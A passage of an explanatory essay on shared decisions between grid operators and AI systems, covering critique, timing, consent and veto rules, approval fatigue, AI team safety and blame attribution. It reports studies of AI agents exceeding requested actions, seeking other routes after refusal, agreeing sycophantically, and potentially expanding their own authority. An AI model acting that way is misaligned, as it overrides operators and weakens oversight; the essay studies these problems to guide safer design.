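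As a precaution, the system could record its own assessment before it sees the operator's choice. AI Consult's design would allow this, because it already reviews the history and examination before the clinician enters a diagnosis.

An employer can also test for sycophancy by submitting the same situation with different operator plans. For example, if the forecast shows the line overloaded until 20:00, a tester could enter "battery alone" as the operator's plan in one run and "redispatch" in another. A system that approves both is agreeing with the operator instead of checking the plan. The tester should then repeat the first run with a note that the plan comes from the most senior operator on the shift, to see whether the system still objects.

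Developers' rules for their models are also relevant to disagreement. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the others include honesty and human agency. Under the spec, models should serve what people value, within OpenAI's boundaries, and treat people's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what they value.

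These values suggest that the model should raise well-founded objections to an operator's plan and then leave the choice to the operator. An operator who asks the system to check a plan presumably cares more about whether it works than about being praised. But the values are too general to determine how sure the model must be before it interrupts, or whether a €10,000 saving is worth mentioning. The grid company still has to set those thresholds and test whether the model keeps to them.

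### Mirroring: patterns in past decisions

A critique concerns one decision, but some mistakes become visible only over many. Mirroring, which belongs to the AI4REALNET project's Supportive AI Framework, is meant to show operators these patterns. Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, give several examples:

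- comparing what the operator expected to happen in the network with what did happen, to reveal a tendency toward optimism or pessimism;
- showing which indicators the operator consulted before a decision and which they ignored;
- pointing out that an operator regularly favours one class of service over others;
- showing where in the network the operator was looking, next to where the warning signs were.

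The first of these might show that, over 12 storms, the grid operator expected storms to end an average of 25 minutes earlier than they did. That would explain why the operator favors the battery, and the operator could correct for the error next time. It also provides some of the feedback that control rooms otherwise lack, since everyone can see when a storm ended.

Other patterns are harder to interpret. Suppose an operator used the battery in seven of ten overloads, while colleagues use it in half of theirs. Someone with no special preference would use it at least seven times in ten about 17 per cent of the time by chance. The operator may also have handled more of the short overloads, for which the battery is the right choice. Presenting such a pattern as a bias could lead a good operator to abandon good decisions. The mirror should therefore show how many cases the pattern is based on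 and let the operator look at each one.

Hamouche and colleagues present a design method but report no trials with operators. The closest field evidence comes from Penda, which showed clinicians their own "left in red" rates and how they ranked among their colleagues. Many were surprised by their ranking. The rates improved for most clinicians, but toward the end they worsened again among the tenth who left the most alerts unresolved. Korom and colleagues suspect that this group had stopped engaging, so the feedback may have been least effective for the clinicians who most needed to improve.

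### Coaching or surveillance

The same records that help an operator learn also let an employer monitor the operator. Irandoust reports an argument that people may tolerate criticism from a computer better than from a colleague because it stays private. At Penda, however, clinical leaders could see what clinicians had written, what the tool had returned and what the final notes contained, for more than 8,000 checks a day. They used this information to coach clinicians and to recognise those who used the tool well.

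There is a good case for measuring unresolved alerts. Patients have an interest in whether clinicians ignore serious warnings. Unresolved alerts fell after managers began to measure them, and the tool's effect on treatment errors was also larger in that period. The organisation could not have discovered that its alerts were arriving too late without reviewing them.

However, the rate measures compliance. Penda recognised that a clinician may leave an alert red because they didn't see it, didn't read it, or read it and disagreed. If the rate affects a clinician's standing, their safest course is to change the plan until the colour changes, even when the tool is wrong. The operator would then formally have the right to decide, but the system would in practice determine the plan. This would bring back the separation of accountability from authority that Lee and colleagues found among bank and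 healthcare workers.

A better measure would be whether the operator's response to an objection was justified, which is what the expert panel assessed in the trial. To make that possible, the system can let operators record why they kept a plan, either by choosing from a short list of reasons, such as "crew on site" or "forecast out of date", or by entering their own. The operator gets credit for a sound disagreement and has a record to rely on if the decision goes wrong. These reviews take experts' time, so an employer can examine only a sample. The employer should also agree with staff in advance on who may see individual records and whether managers may use them for discipline. Tracking where operators look needs particular care, because it records them even when they have made no mistake.

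### Does critique preserve skill?

People who let a system solve their problems may lose the ability to solve them. Hamouche and colleagues compare this to a mathematics teacher who gives students the answers. Agweyu and colleagues, reporting the trial, warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills. They cite a 2025 observational study of endoscopists who had worked with AI.

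Critique should erode the operator's skills less than recommendation does, because the operator decides first and so keeps practising. The Penda data give some support for this. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed at 45 to 50 per cent among those who didn't. The clinicians who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid mistakes that the tool would have pointed out.

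But the study lasted less than three months, and the clinicians had the tool throughout. They may have learned medicine, or learned what to write in the notes to avoid its warnings, and neither guarantees that they would do well without it. Such a tool could also make people less careful over the years, once they come to expect a warning whenever something is wrong.

An employer can test whether operators are losing skill by running the system in shadow mode in a training simulator. The system records its objections without displaying them, and the employer counts how many mistakes the operators make alone. If that number rises from year to year, the operators are losing skill, even if their decisions at work still look good. Grid operators need this test more than most because a storm that overloads a line may also cut their connection to the system that checks their plans.

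## Who may act, who may overrule, and is there time to do it?

The other functions of joint decision making depend on time and authority. Without them, an operator can have a good simulator, truthful answers and an accurate critique and still have no influence on a decision. A critique that arrives too late to act on can only explain what went wrong. Answers to the operator's questions are of little use if the operator has no authority to stop what the system is about to do.

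### Twelve minutes for a decision

In another invented overload, on a different day, an alarm sounds at 14:00 and the line will disconnect at 14:20. The remedy is a switching sequence across several substations, which takes 8 minutes. The last time to decide is therefore 14:12, the deadline minus this lead time. The control room has 20 minutes' warning but only 12 minutes to decide. The table shows one way to divide those 12 minutes, also with invented durations.

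| Start | Step | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Read the alarm and work out what has happened | 2 |
| 14:02 | Simulate two switching plans | 4 |
| 14:06 | Ask the system one question | 1 |
| 14:07 | Read the system's critique of the better plan | 1 |
| 14:08 | Simulate a corrected plan | 2 |
| 14:10 | Read the critique of the corrected plan | 1 |
| 14:11 | Decide and give the order | 1 |

Twelve minutes is enough for three simulations, one question and two critiques, if nothing goes wrong. A three-minute phone call about repair crews would use up the time needed to simulate and check the corrected plan. If the first objection came at 14:10, the operator would know the plan was faulty but have no time to test another.

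Lead times also vary. If 8 minutes is the average, some switching sequences will take 9 or 10, and an order at 14:12 will be too late for those. A careful company would plan for a slow sequence. If that takes 10 minutes, the last time to decide is 14:10.

As in the earlier overload, a half-hour battery can give the operator time for a slower remedy. If the operator starts the battery at 14:19, the deadline for deciding on switching moves to 14:41. Planning ahead also helps. Mussi and colleagues report that operators plan some remedies in advance when the lead time is critical or the risk is high, and use fast-acting ones in real time.

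### What happens when nobody answers

At 14:12 the operator may be on the telephone, busy with another alarm or still undecided. The possible rules of authority differ in what happens in these cases.

| Rule | If nobody responds by 14:12 | Who then carries role responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| **The human decides.** The system advises, and the operator gives the order. | Nothing happens, and the line disconnects at 14:20 | The operator, if the alarm left enough time to act; otherwise whoever set the staffing and the alarms |
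| **The system acts on consent.** It prepares a plan and carries it out once the operator approves. | Nothing happens, and the line disconnects at 14:20 | The operator for not answering; the managers for how and when the system asks |
| **The system acts unless vetoed.** It announces a plan and carries it out unless the operator stops it. | The system switches | The managers who authorised automatic action; the operator too, if there was a real chance to object |
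| **Either may stop the other.** Both can start an action, and each can block the other's. | An action that one of them has started goes ahead; otherwise the line disconnects | The operator for their own actions and blocks; the managers for the system's |

The last column lists only people who could have done what the duty required. It excludes the system because the system can't account to anyone for its performance.

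Under a consent rule, silence leads to an outage, and under a veto rule it leads to switching. A company can compare the two. Let e be the probability that the system's plan does serious harm, H the cost of that harm, and L the cost of losing the line. If the plan otherwise works and costs little, acting on silence is better on average when

eH < L

If the outage costs €200,000 and a harmful plan costs €2 million, the veto rule does better as long as fewer than one plan in ten is harmful. But a repair worker inside a substation would reasonably object to having their safety weighed against the cost of an outage. The company can instead make safety a condition, allowing automatic switching only when the system has current crew records showing nobody on site.

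An operator with a veto also needs enough time to use it. If the system announces its plan at 14:11, the operator has a minute to understand it and object, whereas an announcement at 14:04 leaves eight minutes.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) suggests where each kind of rule fits in critical infrastructure. It would require human approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service or reconfiguring a network. For predictive maintenance and steady operation, it recommends that the system act under a supervisor who can override it. Balancing a grid within milliseconds has to be automatic because people are too slow. In an unexpected crisis, people should set the system's goals and limits.

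Sharma and Pursiainen base this scheme on earlier research, EU law and technical standards, but do not test it in a control room. The scheme would require consent for substation switching, so the company would still need a plan for when nobody answers a request.

### When the system should act first

Designers often say that the human must always have final authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue against this as a general principle. They consider a driver who fails to react when the car ahead brakes hard. A warning prevents the accident only if three things happen, so its chance of success is

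P(system detects the danger) × P(system detects that the driver isn't braking) × P(driver responds in time)

Automatic braking doesn't depend on the last factor. With invented probabilities of 95, 99 and 80 per cent for the three factors, the warning prevents 75 per cent of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 94 per cent. Needless warnings and needless braking are equally likely, because they result from the same detection errors. But a needless warning is mostly annoying, while needless braking could cause a rear-end collision.

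Inagaki and Sheridan then consider a driver who starts to change lanes in front of a faster car. The system could warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel (a soft block, which a determined driver can overcome), or ignore the driver's steering altogether (a hard block). The hard block prevents the most accidents, but it also prevents a safe manoeuvre if the system has misjudged the traffic.

In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept the hard block. The simulated system made no mistakes, so their reluctance can't have come from seeing it make errors. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that steps in when they have failed to act, but resist one that prevents them from doing what they want.

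Soft blocks also suit control rooms better, because the operator may have information that the system lacks. The system should usually ask for confirmation and a reason instead of refusing the order. A hard block makes sense when no additional information could make the action safe, such as sending power into a line that a crew has earthed for repairs.

### Responsibility without authority

In 1985 Woods warned of a "responsibility/authority double-bind", in which the operator has the right to overrule the machine but in practice can only accept or reject its answer. If the consequences of wrongly overruling the machine would be too serious, the operator might never do it. Other operators always reject the machine's output, perhaps by finding reasons to call it unreliable. Woods contrasted this with referring a problem to a human specialist, who generally takes over both the authority and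 the responsibility.

*Behind Human Error*, a 1994 book by Woods and colleagues, explains how hindsight makes the bind worse. People can blame the operator for rejecting correct advice or for following wrong advice. They can even blame an operator who rightly distrusted the advice but then failed to solve the problem another way.

The book also recounts a 1993 study by Hirschhorn of a nuclear power plant. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's managers required staff to follow every written procedure exactly. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Workers could be at fault for breaking a procedure or for following a bad one, and licensed staff risked personal fines. The workers developed a "covert work system", which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". A grid company that required operators to follow the system's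 plans could get the same result, with the added problem that nobody would record the workarounds.

Engineers who design shared control of vehicles use a principle that would prevent the double bind: people should not have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Ability here includes time, information and staff as well as skill. Actual control should lie with someone who has both the ability and the authority, and those with more control should carry more of the responsibility. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues relate the same concepts to meaningful human control in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*.

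The overload at 14:00 shows two ways to break the principle. If the company holds the operator responsible for automatic switching that the operator can't stop, responsibility exceeds authority. If the operator may stop it but learns of the plan only at 14:11, authority exceeds ability. In the second case, the company would have to announce the plan earlier or take back some of the responsibility, because giving the operator more rights would not help.

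### Passing control in time

Control is most easily lost while it passes from one party to the other. If the operator believes the system is handling an overload and the system is waiting for the operator, nobody is handling it. Pilots reduce this risk by having one announce that they are taking control and the other confirm it. An automated car should keep steering until there are clear signs that the driver has taken over, and stop safely if there are none.

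For the overload, the system could ask the operator to acknowledge the alarm by 14:02, and alert a named supervisor if they don't. The battery can serve a similar purpose to pulling over in a car. If nobody has taken over by 14:19, the system could start the battery, provided the company has authorised this in advance.

A better solution is to warn the operator earlier. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a grid assistant raise an alarm when its confidence in its own actions is low. The operator could then take over before a failure without constantly supervising the assistant.

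Marot and colleagues tested the idea in a competition with 100 participants. The entrants' AI agents ran a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks, while a program disconnected lines about once a day. When an agent lost control of the grid, its alarm score was

100 × (1 − |35 − t| / 25)

where t is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure. The best alarm came 35 minutes ahead. Alarms in the last 10 minutes didn't count because they left no time for a study, and alarms more than an hour ahead were too vague. An alarm for the wrong area lost a third of its score, and a failure without a valid alarm cost 200 points.

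Agents also had an "attention budget", which represented the operator's limited patience. Each alarm used one unit. The budget held at most three units and regained 1.5 a day, so an agent that raised alarms too often might be unable to raise one when it needed to.

The two best agents each kept the grid running through 16 of the 24 weeks. One gave a valid warning before 5 of its 8 failures, and the other before 4 of 8. They raised fewer than one alarm a day on average, but often named the wrong area. Some warnings also came too late because the grid failed soon after losing an important line. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

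A follow-up test suggests that useful warnings can become harder to give as agents improve. Marot and colleagues added a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. It gave useful warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 for an agent that took corrective action. The active agent could solve some overloads, so an overload was a weaker sign of failure, and the rule wasted alarms. Adding simulated line failures to the rule raised the numbers to 21 and 13.

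No operators took part in these tests, and the agents are now five years old. The scoring also leaves out how long a remedy takes. If switching takes eight minutes, an alarm 10 minutes before the failure leaves only two minutes to decide. Designers should time alarms by counting back from the last moment to decide, not from the failure. They can't simply make every alarm earlier, because waiting for more data can reduce false alarms, though it leaves the person less time to respond, as Inagaki and Sheridan observe about cars.

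### Adjustable autonomy and co-learning

A company can also change who has authority to suit the situation, which is called adjustable autonomy. On a quiet night, the system might act unless the operator vetoes it, but during a storm it might need the operator's consent first. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose a decision system with eight functions, which include choosing the mode of interaction, learning from the operator's actions, and monitoring the AI for anomalies.

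If the system could change the rule itself, moving from consent to veto, it would be deciding that the operator's silence counts as approval. It would be safer to let the system reduce its own authority at any time but only propose an increase, except in emergencies that the company has defined in advance.

By September 2025, the AI4REALNET project had developed several methods for adjustable autonomy and co-learning, according to its report on CORDIS. One is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's aims from their choices. Another is an interactive search for ways to divide airspace, designed to give operators more control over the result. The project has also built groups of software agents that negotiate with each other while a human "director" supervises.

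The results in that report are technical. For instance, an agent trained by imitation did better than agents trained with deep reinforcement learning. This is useful progress, but it doesn't show that operators and systems make better decisions when they learn from each other.

Co-learning also depends on how the system interprets approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving rather than growing trust. A grid assistant that treated every approval as a preference could learn from approvals an operator gave because they were tired, and then ask less often just when the operator was paying least attention.

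### How people approve the actions of AI agents

Software development now provides the most data on consent rules, because programmers use AI agents that ask permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for the company's own coding agent, including an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests.

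| What people had to approve | Share they refused |
|---|---|
| Individual actions in ordinary use | 3% |
| Plans in ordinary use | 39% |
| The dangerous command, all testers | 13.6% |
| The dangerous command, early in a session | About 17% |
| The dangerous command, after 50 or more requests | About 5% |

A refusal rate of 3 per cent doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. The experiment is stronger evidence, because every tester should have refused the dangerous command, but about six in seven approved it. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

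The testers knew the work wasn't their own, which may have made them less careful. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people. Those who had already approved 50 requests may have been the people who clicked fastest. Anthropic also used the results to justify making the checker its default. Still, the decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

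People refuse more often in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action separately, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

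The group with standing rules blocked about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action. People in this group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but people didn't answer more carefully when they had fewer requests.

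People who approved each action in Yan's study refused far more bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. One explanation is that Yan's participants had only 18 requests to consider, each with its action described in the prompt, and more than a third were out of bounds. A bad request is much easier to miss among dozens of harmless ones. This explanation was formed after the fact, and no experiment varied these features together. Grid operators would probably be closer to the testers' situation, with many sound proposals and a rare dangerous one.

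The wording of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about AI agents and files. In 80, people had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A request to "open coupler 3" has the same fault if it leaves out that a town will then depend on a single line.

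As users of Claude Code gain experience, they in effect move from a consent rule to a veto rule. The Decoder reports from an Anthropic study that new users let it run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt more often, although The Decoder describes that increase as small. A veto rule may be sensible for code that users can restore, but an injury in a substation can't be undone.

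These findings support asking people to approve whole plans instead of single steps, and asking less often. People refuse plans far more often than individual actions, though some of those refusals are probably ordinary requests for changes. An automatic checker can examine the steps, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

A refusal should also include its reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route when someone denies them permission. If the operator refuses one switching step without mentioning the crew, the system may propose another step in the same substation.

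### Disagreement at the deadline

Suppose that at 14:11 the system still recommends switching. The operator suspects a crew is inside one of the substations, but the maintenance department hasn't answered the phone. There is no time to gather more evidence, so a rule set beforehand has to determine what happens.

If the operator and the system can each stop the other, the operator blocks the switching and the system may block whatever the operator proposes instead. If it does, the line disconnects at 14:20, which both were trying to prevent. A mutual veto therefore needs a fallback that either can start and neither can block. The battery is a good choice because it is cheap, starts quickly and moves the decision deadline to 14:41, by which time the maintenance department may have answered.

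Where there is no such fallback, the simplest rule is that the lead operator's choice stands. The company can still require the operator to give priority to some objections. A possible danger to people should outweigh a cost saving, whoever points out the danger. The system should record both proposals and the reasons for them.

### When several share responsibility

Sharing a decision can also make each participant do less. If two operators receive the same request for approval, each may assume the other is examining it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it can also affect teams of AI agents.

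*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, all running on Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, each had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 per cent of cases and keep average costs below $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. For the three models with the largest gaps, the share of cases caught was 35 to 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. For two older or smaller models, the difference was 5 points or less.

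Agents in teams often stayed within their own part of the job. They were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a harmful result when they found one. Differences in testing, finding harm and attempting repairs statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in this task. The link was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies on the sepsis task. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points, though the effect varied across models. The most reliable remedy, a safety lead combined with a written statement of the safety requirements, raised the share by 32 points.

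There is some reason to expect a similar benefit in mixed teams, since the idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on people. But the experiments tested only one developer's models and included no humans. Their safety lead could also read and change everything the team produced, which a human operator can't do for eight agents in 12 minutes. Naming the operator as safety lead without giving them time and information would put them back in Woods's double bind.

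A mixed team could instead have an AI agent check the whole plan and give one named person the authority to stop it. Nobody tested this arrangement in the study, so a company should try it in a training simulator first. For the overload at 14:00, the written rules could name the lead operator as the person who confirms that the substations are clear, and forbid the system from switching without that confirmation. The system would have to request confirmation as soon as the alarm sounds, while there is still time to telephone the crew.

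## Who answers when a joint decision goes wrong?

Written rules assign duties in advance, but after an accident people still have to work out whose conduct caused it, whom to blame and who must pay. Even people who agree on every fact can disagree on each of these questions.

In another version of the substation accident, the system can read the maintenance department's crew records, and its task is to object to switching if they list anyone on site. The operator's task is to telephone the department before any switching. At 16:00 the link to the records fails, and from then on the system uses an old copy. At 16:30 a repair worker enters the substation. The system finds nobody listed in its copy and raises no objection. The operator, who has two other alarms waiting, takes the lack of an objection as a good sign and approves the switching at 17:44 without telephoning, and the switching injures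 the worker.

### What would have happened otherwise?

Counterfactual methods compare what happened with what would have happened if one party had acted differently. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, score an action a against a reference action a′:

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(harm | a) − P(harm | a′)}

The score is the amount by which the action raised the probability of harm. An action that lowered the probability scores zero.

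Suppose switching was certain to injure the worker. A telephone call would have revealed the worker only nine times in ten, because sometimes nobody answers, and the operator would have heeded a warning from the system eight times in ten.

| What changes | Chance of injury | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | – |
| The operator telephones | 10% | 90 points |
| The system warns | 20% | 80 points |
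| Both | 2% | 98 points |

The operator scores 0.9 and the system 0.8. The scores add to 1.7 rather than one because they aren't shares of a single quantity. Each compares the accident with a different hypothetical evening, one with the call and the other with the warning, and the call and the warning would mostly have prevented the same injury.

The scores can also add up to less than one. Suppose the company had used a veto rule, under which the system would have switched unless the operator stopped it, and the operator would have ordered switching even without the recommendation. Each party then scores zero when its action is compared with doing nothing, although the worker would have been safe if both had held back. But the operator scores one when the comparison is with using the veto. An investigator therefore has to choose the reference action carefully, and the sensible choice is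 the action that the party's duty required.

Some methods ensure that the shares add up. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. Here the call reduces the risk by 90 points if it comes first and by 18 if it comes after the warning, so the operator's share is 54 points. The system's share is 44, and the two shares add up to the 98 points that both parties could have achieved together. Qi and colleagues object that such methods may assign a party more blame simply because it did more of the work.

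Their own rules for single accidents cover a simpler arrangement than joint decision making. In that arrangement, a model decides alone when it is confident and passes other cases to a person.

| Would a person working alone have avoided the harm? | Did the model pass the case on? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on |
| No | No | The AI and whoever designed that rule |
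| No | Yes | The person who decided |

Qi and colleagues argue that a responsible system should always consider asking the person. They therefore judge the system in the second row by that standard as well as by its actual effect, even though asking would have changed nothing.

The rules are harder to apply to the substation. If the operator would have forgotten to telephone even without the system, the operator is responsible under the last row. If the operator would normally have telephoned but trusted the system's silence, the system made the difference, and the designers belong on the list. The answer depends on how this operator works unaided, which the company can estimate only from training sessions or past shifts. The rules also list "the AI" as a responsible party, which makes sense only for causal responsibility.

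### A reasonable decision that ends badly

A counterfactual score doesn't measure whether the decision was sensible at the time. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) opens with the case of UBS, a Swiss bank that lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011. An internal system had issued a warning, but nobody acted on it, and the chief executive resigned. Bank warning systems produce many false alarms, though, so ignoring a warning isn't automatically a fault.

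They offer three retrospective measures. The first is the entropy measure again, and the other two apply to single events. The second estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the third estimates how reasonable the chosen action was.

In their worked example, one case in five is a real fault. An alert system reports a fault, and that alert alone would put the probability of a real fault at 72 per cent. The person's own observation alone would put it at 1 per cent. Combining the two correctly gives 8 per cent. The person ignores the alert, and the fault turns out to be real.

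To measure the person's share of the information, Douer and Meyer use the Jensen-Shannon distance, D, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

Share = D(combined, system only) / [D(combined, system only) + D(combined, person only)]

The distances are 0.58 and 0.16, which gives the person a share of about 79 per cent. How reasonable the action was depends on the expected payoffs of obeying and ignoring the alert. A correct answer earns 10 points, a needless reaction loses 10 and a missed fault loses 20. Obeying the alert has an expected value of −8.4 points and ignoring it 7.6, so ignoring it was fully reasonable. The person did nothing wrong, even though they supplied most of the information behind a harmful decision.

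The measure of reasonableness depends on the units used for payoffs, a weakness that matters in a dispute. It is e raised to the power of the chosen action's expected value minus the best action's. Obeying the alert scores practically zero in the example, but the same choice scores 85 per cent if the investigator divides every payoff by 100, for instance to count in hundreds of euros.

The measure is also based only on the information the person had. The operator who approved switching had seen no sign of a crew, so the approval could score well even though the operator should have checked for one. An investigator can correct this by adding "telephone first" to the possible actions and comparing the approval with it.

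### How people assign blame

When people judge accidents informally, they don't consistently use counterfactuals. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, showed 50 people 16 simulated car journeys to work, all of which ended late. In each journey, a person who knew about closed roads shared the driving with an AI that knew about congestion. Partway through, the AI asked the person to decide who should drive the rest of the way.

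The journeys came in pairs with the same route and the same decisions. In one journey of each pair, the opposite decision about who should drive would have got the car there on time. In the other, the car would have been late either way. Participants held the person 6.5 points more responsible in the first case, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 95 per cent interval ran from −0.75 to 13.78, so the true effect could be zero.

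Across all the journeys, participants held the human more responsible than the AI. The human's responsibility rating rose when the decision was poor given the information available, but the AI's did not change. The AI's rating very closely tracked how long it had driven (a correlation of 0.96 across the 16 journeys). For 21 of the 50 participants, driving time also best predicted how they judged the human. A person who reasons this way could blame the operator less than someone using a counterfactual analysis would, because the system did most of the work before 17:44.

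Calling a machine AI seems to make people willing to blame it. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) gave 746 people a short story about a driver whose warning assistant was either on or off, and asked them to rate responsibility on a 200-point scale.

| Effect of having the AI assistant on | After a crash | After an avoided crash |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's rating | 28 points lower | 43 points lower |
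| Assistant's rating | 47 points higher | 137 points higher |

Even with the assistant on, people rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant for a crash, but rated the two about equally responsible for avoiding one. They gave the assistant credit much more readily than blame. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the steering wheel.

In a follow-up with 194 people, the stories described the same assistant without calling it AI. Participants rated the assistant no more responsible for a crash when it was on than when it was off. But they rated the driver 17 points less responsible when it was on, not far from the 28-point drop in the main study. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people blame an AI assistant than that AI in particular excuses the driver.

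Participants in both studies called the assistant a tool. They may have been using "responsible" in its causal sense, which would make their answers less contradictory than they look.

### Judging doctors who overrule an AI system

An operator who overrules the system may fear that a court will treat this as proof of carelessness. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested how people judge professionals who follow or reject an AI's advice. In the study, 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians judged a case in which chemotherapy harmed a cancer patient. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

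These groups matter because juries usually decide malpractice cases in the United States, while German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
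| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The published average of 60.07 for physicians in the third row is evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

All three groups judged doctors who rejected standard advice more harshly than those who accepted it. When the advice was unusual, the groups gave about the same ratings to doctors who accepted it and those who rejected it. Tacconelli and colleagues call these ratings statistically equivalent, but under their test, ratings could differ by up to half a standard deviation and still count as equivalent.

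In both the second and third rows, the patient received the unusual dose. American laypeople and German physicians found that dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. German laypeople made no clear distinction. The AI's agreement can thus protect a professional who departs from normal practice, at least before some audiences.

This is mildly reassuring for the grid operator, because every average was above the middle of the scale, including those for doctors who overruled the system. But the stories contained no private information like a phone call about a crew, and participants gave their ratings without hearing lawyers or expert witnesses. The ratings also date from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

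### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame when a system fails, even though that person may have had little control over what it did. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it.

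*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, in Arizona in March 2018. An Uber employee sat at the wheel of the test car. She was supposed to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, because touching either would switch off the automation. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it hit the pedestrian.

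| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The employee is looking down, allegedly at a video on her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian but misclassifies her |
| 1.5 | The car first predicts a collision |
| 0.2 | The car warns the employee |
| 0.02 | The employee takes the wheel |

The employee was at fault for not watching the road. But the software had no category for someone crossing outside a crosswalk, its warning came too late for anyone to act on, and investigators criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. No court found Uber at fault, though it reached a settlement with the victim's family, so Chiodo and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any way.

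The experiments on blame support part of Elish's idea. People generally blame the human more than the machine, and closer involvement can increase the human's blame. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), participants held the supervisor of a supervised AI system more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They held everyone else connected with the system less responsible when it was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. A company that appoints a nominal supervisor may therefore shift blame from itself to that person.

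In the substation, the operator is an obvious crumple zone because they skipped a required telephone call, which is easy to explain to a reporter. It takes longer to explain why the developer let the system stay silent after the link failed, or why the company left one person to handle three alarms.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act addresses some of this in advance, by requiring human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to enable those people, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

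- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the act's term for over-reliance;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

These duties cover several conditions for a fair joint decision. The grid system arguably fails the first, because its operator couldn't easily tell that the crew records were out of date. But Article 14 doesn't require the system to simulate the operator's ideas or criticise their plan, and it sets no minimum time for a decision. A lawyer could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in twenty seconds, though the article doesn't settle that question.

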